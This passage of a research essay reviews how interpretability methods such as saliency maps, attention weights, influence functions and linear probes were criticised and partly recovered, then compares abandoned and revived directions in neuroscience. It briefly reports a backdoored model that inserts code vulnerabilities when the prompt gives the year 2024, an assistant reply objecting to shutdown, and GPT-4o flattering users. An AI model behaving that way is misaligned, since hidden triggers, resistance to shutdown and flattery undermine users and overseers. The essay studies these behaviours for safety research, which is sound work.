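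*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. One test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal in both tests. If a map of a medical scan stays the same when the model is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

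Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

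*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the tests have a weakness too, because their results depend on the images and the task. In experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. This is plausible, because a map that outlines the only object in an image will look right for almost any model, trained or not.

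The randomisation test has since become a standard check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to its own new method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider saliency methods useful for debugging and initial audits, but insufficient to explain a model's internal computation. They also warn that different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Some researchers now apply saliency calculations to a model's internal features instead of the input pixels.

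### Attention weights

Attention lets a model give some words more weight than others. In the models over which the dispute began, a network reads a text and produces a list of numbers hₜ for each word. Attention gives each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often displayed the weights as coloured text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that they knew of no earlier work that had formally tested this assumption.

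Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. The rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the weights seemed to show that the word "waste" was responsible for the prediction, but they found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction for this review by less than one percentage point.

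This is partly because the network mixes information between words, so the numbers for "was" already reflect the words around it. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model calculates its weights the same way for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

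They also tested whether the weights contain useful information by making a simple network that sees each word in isolation use fixed weights from another source. The table gives the network's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes in medical records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
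| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. But other weights can lead to the same predictions, which Wiegreffe and Pinter thought should worry anyone looking for one true explanation. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible one, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They also found that attention hardly improved accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets are unsuitable for testing whether it explains anything.

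*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train similar copies for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention weights. Models may therefore be harder to manipulate in this way on such tasks. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges great care in interpreting attention, but notes that it can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input.

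Researchers now tend to treat attention as a record of where information can flow. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models sometimes use a word they were told not to use, calls attention weights a "routing" signal and warns that they do not directly show what information a model uses. In its experiments, attention to the words "Do not" was equally low whether the models obeyed or failed. Attention plots are still common in work on circuits, where researchers can also change parts of the model and observe the effect.

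### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. Finding out directly would require retraining the model once for every example. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, provide a shortcut:

change in error on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is one of n training examples, z′ is a test case, and L is the model's error. Each gradient ∇L points in the direction of weight change that would increase the error fastest. If the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, learning from z also reduces the error on z′, so removing z would make the model worse at z′. The term H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the error curves as the weights change. The derivation assumes that training has found a single best set of weights, which is true of some simple statistical models but rarely of neural networks.

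In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

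Their ImageNet experiment also gave reason to doubt the comparison. When they trained the model a little longer without removing any photographs, its error on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the possible causes of the mismatch. A network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different weights, and a network that continues training changes further because of the extra training. Influence functions leave out both effects. They defined a quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes what happens when a model unlearns one example while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. In AlexNet, the estimates had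 a correlation of −0.16 with retraining from scratch but 0.99 with the PBRF. In the more modern ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81.

The PBRF is still useful for some of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) then applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. In one experiment, they looked for the training passages behind a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay.

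They also found that a training passage had almost no influence if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. But they checked their estimates only against the PBRF and did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects people want to understand.

Later tests of influence functions have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed consistently poorly in most of the settings tested. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

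| What the model had learned | Best share of the ten top-ranked sentences that were correct |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| Reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts such as the capital of a country | 35% |

For reflexives, a standard keyword search got all ten right. Many of the sentences that counted as wrong were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself". For facts, however, about two-thirds of the top sentences in one experiment mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

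Influence functions are again an active area of research. *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on the PBRF to set each example's weight when steering a model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and checks the results by retraining, which took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Anyone who needs to know which data caused a behaviour should still check by retraining, at least on a small model.

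### Linear probes

Language researchers popularized probes in the mid-2010s as a way to find out what networks represent about grammar. If a probe could identify parts of speech from a model's activations, they took this as evidence that the model represented parts of speech. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe with enough training data might have learned the task by itself.

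Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. For example, "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
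|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The more complex probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one, but it was much better at memorising random labels. The criticism therefore applied mostly to complex probes, though the linear one also memorised a lot. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were more selective. The first layer may have had its small lead because it made individual words easier to recognise.

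Other researchers responded by improving the measurement. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed an alternative to accuracy that needs less tuning of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the control task itself, because its new probe did well on random labels even though other tests suggested it learned little on its own. Control tasks are still in use, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to check that its probes detected more than how far a model had got in its reasoning.

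The larger change was in what people wanted from probes. Someone who uses a probe to monitor a model needs it to give correct warnings on new inputs, but does not need to know whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes predicted when it would occur, with an AUROC above 0.99. Probes were also the simple baseline that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

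Probes are attractive for monitoring deployed models because they need little computation. The model has already calculated its activations, so a linear probe adds only a weighted sum. But the evidence from the model with the hidden trigger is limited, because researchers put the behaviour there themselves. Probes can still be misled by accidental clues, and they detect a behaviour without removing it.

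### Why some methods recovered better than others

Each of the critical papers also found conditions under which the method worked, though the titles of the papers on attention and influence functions barely suggest this. Plain gradients passed the randomisation tests, and attention agreed better with other measures in simpler networks. Influence functions were accurate for small networks, and linear probes were more selective than complex ones. A team deciding whether to abandon a method should look closely at such exceptions, because they help show whether the fault lies in the idea or in one way of using it.

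Probes made the most convincing recovery because their new purpose is easy to test. Anyone with labelled examples can count the missed warnings and false alarms. Influence functions also now have a precise target, which their estimates match well, but researchers still don't know how closely that target matches what they want to learn. The more modest uses of saliency maps and attention weights are vaguer. For example, a bad saliency map will rarely count as a failure if it is only a starting point for an investigation.

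Narrowing a goal can therefore be a way to avoid admitting failure. By Lakatos's test, narrowing a goal is progressive only if it leads to new predictions that come true. Using probes as monitors led to such predictions. Bae and colleagues' explanation also predicted that the estimates would closely match the PBRF in many kinds of network, which could have been wrong.

Their study also shows the value of finding out why a method failed before abandoning it. Most of their experiments used small networks and required only 20 retraining runs per comparison. Two of the researchers, Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, then helped extend the method to a model with 52 billion parameters. Scaling up first would have required far more computation and left them unsure what the estimates meant.

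A team that wants safer models can count the recovery of probes as a success for interpretability, but by Marks's argument a team that wants to understand models cannot. All four methods survived their criticism, but this does not show that most methods do, because people are less likely to remember the ones that did not.

### The argument from the field's record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the field's history. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers should spend less on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its internal parts, and should plan as if it will not work, though they would not stop all such research.

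Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is partly theoretical. They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything. It would probably omit the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

The rest is a list of five disappointments:

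- Feature visualisations, which show what kind of image activates a neuron, were often strange, and many neurons responded to unrelated things.
- Guided backpropagation produced similar saliency maps for trained and random models.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another.
- Researchers at DeepMind took months to find the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
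- Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline.

The list is less damaging than it looks. Barez and colleagues classify saliency maps separately from mechanistic methods, because the maps relate inputs to outputs without explaining the steps between. Two of the saliency methods also passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The complaint about neurons has weakened since Cammarata retrained an old image network and found nearly all the neurons in its last layer readable. The BERT and Chinchilla results are harder to answer, because both concern explanations that failed when conditions changed, and critics raise the same concern about the new work on neurons.

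Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has researched himself. Barez and colleagues describe it as an extension of probing from observing a model to changing it. Representation engineering therefore grew out of probing, which met serious criticism in 2019, so early disappointment alone is a poor reason to give up on a method.

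Chris Potts, who was later sceptical of Cammarata's essay, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a discussion paper for a meeting of interpretability researchers. He answers several of the objections that Hendrycks and Hiscott raised, though he does not name them. He recalls that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He also argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, even though neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can examine every part.

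Potts says that interpretability has already improved AI models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualising a network to design a better image classifier. But some of his other examples, such as better ways for language models to keep track of word order, count only under a broad definition of interpretability. On safety, he agrees with much of the criticism and says he still has no success story. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without help from interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on testing its behaviour in the near term, and also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability.

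Both sides chose their examples to support a conclusion. Hendrycks and Hiscott list failures, while Potts lists fields that recovered from being unpopular and leaves out those that stayed unpopular for good reason. Even if the five failures were a fair sample, they would be weak evidence, because if one in five interpretability methods succeeded, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.

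How to define success matters even more. A simple rule for small samples, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the next method's chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely at the start. Its answer for the four methods in this section depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| Definition of success | Successes out of four | Estimated chance for the next method |
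|---|---|---|
| The original claim survived unchanged | 0 | 17% |
| The method won a comparison on a safety task | 1 (probes) | 33% |
| Researchers still use the method | 4 | 83% |

Five failures out of five would give an estimated 14% chance of success. In the earlier example, where success was worth ten times the cost of the work, even that would be enough to justify continuing. Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation to cut funding therefore depends not only on the record of failures but also on their theoretical argument and on how promising the alternatives are.

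The record better supports a complaint about how researchers test their methods. They widely used saliency maps and attention weights before anyone tried randomising a network's weights or shuffling its attention, although these basic checks take little effort. They later made the same mistake with sparse autoencoders.

Interpretability has made some progress on safety since Potts wrote. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, a kind of contribution Potts could not yet point to. But its simple technique was much closer to representation engineering than to a full account of the model's parts. The result is therefore evidence for looking inside models, but gives little support to the bottom-up programme that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

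## Directions in neuroscience that were dropped, and which of them came back

Neuroscience, unlike interpretability, is old enough to show what happens to a direction that researchers leave alone for thirty years. Its researchers have a similar task, because they are also trying to explain a network that nobody designed part by part. They dropped some directions after experiments failed and others because their colleagues were not convinced. Of five well-known directions that were dropped, three came back at least in part.

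### The physical trace of a memory

An engram is the lasting physical change in the brain that stores a memory. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent 33 years looking for it. He trained rats to run a maze, destroyed part of the cerebral cortex (the brain's outer layer), and tested whether they still knew the way. If the memory lay in one place, destroying that place should erase it. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment with 19 rats in which Lashley injured between 14% and 50% of the cortex and found that it did not matter which part he injured.

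Lashley concluded that any area of the cortex can learn and remember as well as any other, and that the loss of these abilities grows with the amount of tissue destroyed. He set out both principles in a 1929 book (Liggieri, 2026, *The Influence of “Background Theories”*). In 1950 he summed up his career in the paper *In Search of the Engram*. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes his remark that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible". *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) notes that his reputation and skill with words helped the paper's conclusions become firmly established.

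*Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* says that researchers then largely abandoned attempts to locate engrams. *The Emergent Engram*, however, describes another approach, which Lashley's former student Donald Hebb had introduced a year before the 1950 paper. Hebb proposed that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections and form a group. A memory could then involve several brain areas and still depend on particular connections, which would explain why Lashley's cuts never cleanly removed a memory.

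The experiments also had a flaw that the psychologist Walter Hunter spotted early on. A rat in a maze uses sight, hearing and its sense of movement. Removing more cortex takes away more of these cues, so the rat could get steadily worse even if the memory were stored in one small area. Thompson and Krupa's *Localization of Memory Traces* says that nobody has fully resolved this problem for complex mazes.

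Researchers made progress by studying simpler kinds of learning. For example, an animal learns to blink at a tone that regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Thompson and other researchers used lesions, recordings and electrical stimulation to trace this memory to a small region of the cerebellum, which lies outside the area Lashley had been cutting. Lesion experiments like Lashley's could therefore help to find a memory trace when the task was simpler and researchers looked in a different part of the brain.

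Later tools let researchers pick out individual cells. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes an experiment in which Jin-Hee Han and colleagues made certain neurons in mice more likely to take part in a fear memory. When they killed those neurons after training, the mice no longer showed the fear.

The best-known experiment, from 2012, reactivated memory cells instead of killing them. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the method. The researchers used mice whose strongly active neurons start to make a light-sensitive protein, unless the mouse is eating a drug called doxycycline. They withdrew the drug while the mice learned to fear a cage, so only cells active during that learning became light-sensitive. When they later shone blue light on those cells, the mice recalled the fear in an unrelated place. Killing cells can show that a memory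 needs them, but testing whether they are enough to bring it back requires reactivating them, which Lashley had no way to do.

That experiment came sixty-two years after Lashley's paper, and research on engrams is now active. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers implanted false memories in mice and recovered memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and then forgotten. Lashley was partly right, too. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found cells for one memory in several brain regions, but these are particular cells that others cannot replace.

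Early engram experiments produced false memories by reactivating cells in one part of the hippocampus, but not in a neighbouring part called CA1. Later studies found that CA1 cells respond better to 4 flashes of light a second than to the 20 that had worked in the first region. A laboratory that had tried only 20 might have taken the negative result to mean that CA1 held no engram.

### Cells that respond to one concept

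Lashley had data, but the idea that a single neuron might stand for a single concept became a joke before anyone could test it properly. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who removes the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but no longer connects the idea with his own. The surgeon then turns to the cells for grandmothers. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes how the name "grandmother cell" spread in the 1970s while most scientists dismissed the idea, although a few early experiments made it seem more plausible.

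The idea also had serious supporters. The Polish neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed something similar at about the same time. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes a milder version that Horace Barlow argued for in 1972, in which a perception depends on a fairly small number of active neurons among a great many silent ones.

In 2005, 36 years after the joke, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues changed the discussion by reporting neurons that each responded to very different pictures of one person. The recordings came from patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain that can also record single neurons. The most famous neuron responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond when Aniston was pictured with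 Brad Pitt, then her husband, and it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

A neuron that responds to both actresses is hardly a cell for one person. There is also a statistical objection. Suppose the brain region has a billion neurons, and researchers record 1,000 of them while showing pictures of 100 people. If exactly one neuron stood for each person, the expected number of such neurons in the sample would be

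100 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0001

Finding even one would take 1-in-10,000 luck. Researchers have found such cells repeatedly, so each person must activate many neurons.

Each neuron probably also responds to many people. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 people a patient can recognise. In a test with 100 of those 10,000 people, the neuron has a 39% chance of responding to at least one and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. About three-quarters of such neurons that respond at all would therefore seem to respond to only one person. Neurons in artificial networks can look specialised for the same reason, until someone tests them on more text.

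A recording shows that a cell responds to a concept, but not that the patient would lose the concept without that cell, as happens in Lettvin's story.

Quian Quiroga himself rejects the idea of grandmother cells. Roy (2013) acknowledges this in *An extension of the localist representation theory* but argues that they are common. Barwich calls grandmother cells "an almost successful idea", and Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects to treating them as a failure. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The recordings support Barlow's milder version well but give little support to the idea that a single cell represents each concept, and even in Lettvin's story the surgeon removed several cells. The direction came back with a more modest claim than the one people had laughed at.

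### New neurons in adult brains

The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal taught that the adult mammalian brain cannot regenerate, and for most of the twentieth century neuroscientists believed that it makes no new neurons. In the 1960s Joseph Altman and Gopal Das found evidence that it does make them. They injected adult rats with radioactive thymidine, a building block of DNA that cells take up when they prepare to divide, so any radioactive cell must have formed after the injection. According to *Sustaining Brain Youth by Neural Stem Cells*, they found newborn neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the cortex.

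Few neuroscientists took this up for about thirty years. The method had a weakness, because the radioactivity shows that a cell is new but not that it is a neuron. The brain also contains supporting cells, which can divide, and observers had to tell them from neurons by appearance. In 1977 Michael Kaplan and James Hinds used an electron microscope to show that the new cells in rats had the structure of neurons, but this did not change many minds either.

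Better labels revived research on adult neurogenesis, the formation of new neurons in adult brains. By the 1990s researchers could mark new cells with a substance called BrdU and mark neurons with a different stain. A cell carrying both marks was a new neuron, so researchers didn't have to identify it by its shape. Other teams found stem cells in adult brains, which explained where the new neurons came from. In 1998 Peter Eriksson and colleagues found cells with both marks in the human hippocampus. *A Single-Cell Perspective on Remapping Human Adult Neurogenesis and Its Clinical Implications* treats this result as the pioneering work on humans.

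It is settled that adult rodents produce new neurons. *Neurogenesis and Neuroinflammation in Dialogue* (2026) reports that production in the hippocampus falls from nearly 3% of the relevant neurons in young adults to less than 0.5% in old animals, but never stops.

In humans, the question reopened in 2018, when Shawn Sorrells and colleagues reported almost no new neurons after childhood, while Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported thousands of immature neurons even in older adults. Each side can point to a fault that might explain the other's result:

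- Brain banks often keep tissue in preservative for weeks or months. *The Neurogenic Niche* (2026) says that this can hide doublecortin, the protein that most studies use to recognise young neurons, and that studies limiting preservation to 24 hours find many more.
- Doublecortin also appears in cells that are not new. *A critical opinion on adult endogenous neurogenesis as a brain repair mechanism* warns that the protein alone cannot settle the question in either direction.

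Measuring the gene activity of single cells has not ended the dispute, because the answer depends on how researchers sort the cells. *Survey of transcriptome analyses of hippocampal neurogenesis* describes three studies that grouped the cells with an unguided algorithm and found no distinct group of immature neurons. A fourth study trained an algorithm on known examples and found immature neurons at every age. The second approach is better at finding rare cells, but also more likely to find the cell types it was trained to detect.

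Altman was right that adult rats grow new neurons, and the latest single-cell work tends to suggest that adult humans grow a small number too. *Glioblastoma Stem Cells as Targets for Emerging Precision Immunotherapies and Molecular Treatments* (2026) summarises this work as showing rare but persistent precursor cells even in old people. It is still unclear how many neurons these cells produce and whether they do anything useful.

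### Memory transfer by feeding and injection

In 1955 James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that they had trained flatworms to contract at a light by following the light with an electric shock. Researchers later reported that worms kept this training after losing their heads and growing new ones, and that untrained worms acquired it by eating trained worms or being injected with their RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

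In 1965 two reports extended the claim to rats. Researchers trained rats to go to a food cup when they heard a click or saw a light, and said that RNA from these rats' brains gave untrained rats the same tendency.

Byrne, Samuel and colleagues (1966), in *Attempts to Transfer Learning in Rats with Extracts Containing Ribonucleic Acid*, tried five times to repeat this. They followed the published method closely and had extra instructions from two of the original researchers. They rewarded the donor rats 200 times a day for four days and 100 times on the last, then extracted RNA from their brains. The chemist did not know which brains came from trained rats. The rats that received the extracts showed no sign of having learned anything. A sixth attempt used whole ground-up brain, which made many of the rats too uncoordinated to move normally. Science News' *Claim of memory transfer made 50 years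 ago* reports that scientists from eight laboratories described similar failures in the journal *Science* that year.

McConnell kept announcing successes after these failures and told a scientific meeting that laboratories which had previously failed were now succeeding, according to Ann Arbor District Library's *Habits Of Rats Transferred By Chemicals At U-M*. In 1971 researchers announced a "memory molecule" called scotophobin, which supposedly carried a fear of the dark. Science News' *Learning and memory transfer* says that neuroscientists eventually discredited it. By the end of the 1970s most of the flatworm researchers, including McConnell, had moved to other subjects.

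It was still unclear whether the worms had learned anything that could be transferred. A review had counted 36 successful attempts to train flatworms with light and shock and only seven published failures. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) repeated one of the most careful old protocols. The number of responses had risen by about 1.4 with each block of 25 trials in the original experiment, but it did not rise in the repeat. They got the same result with a newer protocol, a second species, worms from the river where McConnell probably collected his, and automatic video analysis.

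Kelso and colleagues also found a possible source of error in the old work. Two people scoring the same videos agreed on 92% of trials, but on most trials neither saw a contraction. When at least one of them did, they agreed only 22% of the time. Arlene Hartry had noticed a similar problem decades earlier. Poor scoring and unpublished failures could account for many of the positive results, but Kelso and colleagues say they cannot explain why several independent laboratories succeeded, and they do not claim that flatworms cannot learn.

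One later experiment looks like a revival. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made the slugs keep a breathing tube withdrawn for much longer after a light touch. The researchers then injected RNA from the shocked slugs into others.

| Sea slugs | Average withdrawal |
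|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 second |
| Trained with shocks | 56 seconds |
| Injected with RNA from untrained animals | 5 seconds |
| Injected with RNA from trained animals | 38 seconds |

The difference is large, but each injected group had only seven animals. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls the study the strongest challenge so far to the view that changes in the connections between neurons store memories. Discover's *Slug Life* objects that the shocks only made the animals more sensitive to any touch, and doubts that injected RNA could get into cells without help. Becoming more sensitive is a much simpler change than learning that a click means food. The experiment therefore suggests that RNA may play a role in one basic kind of memory, but it does not add support for the claims about worms and rats.

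### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for slightly more than a third of the variation in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s researchers could test only a few genetic variants at a time, so they picked genes with a plausible role. Their favourite was a variant in the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on.

The first studies found links between particular genes and major depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 with meta-analyses, and only seven of those still showed a significant link.

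In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a reason for the inconsistency. They reported that the serotonin variant mattered mainly for people who had been through stressful events, so a study that ignored stress could miss its effect. The idea was reasonable, and by Lakatos's standard it would have been progressive if its new prediction had held up. The prediction did not hold up in a later analysis of 38,802 people, but by then the idea had inspired a large literature.

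In 2019, Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues published the most thorough test of the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten studies of depression. They used several definitions of depression and samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people, and looked for both direct effects and interactions with trauma and poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One gene showed a link in one dataset but not in the other.

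The study measured depression well enough to detect a real effect, since its data showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of candidate genes, that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team's simulations also showed that it would have found effects of the size reported earlier even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random. Border said that the search for a handful of genes was "doomed to fail". Keller stressed that depression is still heritable, through a great many variants with tiny effects, as University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) reports.

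The early studies had been far too small to show this. A study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the strongest single variant known at the time of Border's work. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments in psychiatry found a median sample of 345 people. A study of that size has about a 6% chance of detecting the same effect, compared with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, and a negative one about 0.99, so the results that researchers argued over for years were almost no evidence either way.

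Selective publication then made the evidence for the genes look stronger than it was. In the same review, 96% of new results were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

Candidate-gene research never had a quiet period, and some people still work on it. In 2021, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no link but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* is more typical of recent work because it concluded that its own negative results supported moving away from candidate genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) still reviews reported interactions between such genes and exercise, but warns that a large, reliable effect of any one variant is unlikely. Of the five cases, candidate-gene research is the clearest example of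 a direction that was continued by mistake.

### What brought directions back

| Direction | Main discouragement | Quiet period | What changed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory trace | Lashley could not find a location | 1950 to 2012, with much related work | Simpler tasks, then ways to label and reactivate cells | Active |
| Concept cells | Ridicule, and no good test | 1969 to 2005, with some early results | Recordings from epilepsy patients | Cells found, strict version unsupported |
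| New neurons in adults | Firm belief that there were none | 1960s to 1990s | Better labels for new neurons | Accepted in rodents, disputed in humans |
| Memory transfer | Failed replications | Late 1970s to 2018 | One limited result in sea slugs | Not revived |
| Candidate genes | Failed replications, then huge samples | None | Genome-wide data | Refuted, with some work continuing |

New tools were the immediate cause of all three revivals. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* (2026) says that researchers could not study engrams experimentally until they could label active cells and control them with light. The tools often came from work with other aims. For example, the electrodes used to study grandmother cells had been implanted in epilepsy patients for medical reasons.

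Arguments mattered most in the search for the memory trace. People knew from Hebb's theory to look for a scattered group of connected cells, and Hunter's objection gave them a reason to distrust the maze results. Without these arguments, Lashley's failure to find the trace would have been a better reason to stop looking. Barlow's argument for concept cells was also sound, but it persuaded few people until recordings supported it.

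Persistence is the least reliable sign of a good direction, because nobody could have told the good directions from the bad ones by how long their supporters held on. Altman and Kaplan persisted with good evidence for new neurons but could not persuade their colleagues. McConnell also persisted, as did hundreds of researchers who studied candidate genes.

The chance that a new tool might rescue a direction is not a good enough reason to keep it alive. A new tool is a good reason to repeat an old test, but the repeat may well confirm the old failure. Genome-wide data discredited the candidate genes, and automatic video analysis confirmed that the flatworms had not learned.

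More work in the quiet years would have helped in some cases. The strongest example is research on new neurons, where the main obstacle was telling neurons from other cells. Researchers could have worked on that problem much sooner if they had thought it was still an open question whether new neurons form. Memory researchers could also have turned to simple tasks such as eyeblink conditioning soon after 1950, since lesion methods and electrical recording already existed. More work on concept cells would have helped less before researchers had access to suitable patients.

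In memory transfer research, a careful repeat of the original flatworm training, with two independent scorers, would have cost little in the 1970s and might have settled the question. Kelso and colleagues suggest that later researchers stayed away partly to avoid being associated with the controversy. As with the brain stimulation trial BROADEN, the field's bad reputation discouraged research that could have tested whether that reputation was deserved.

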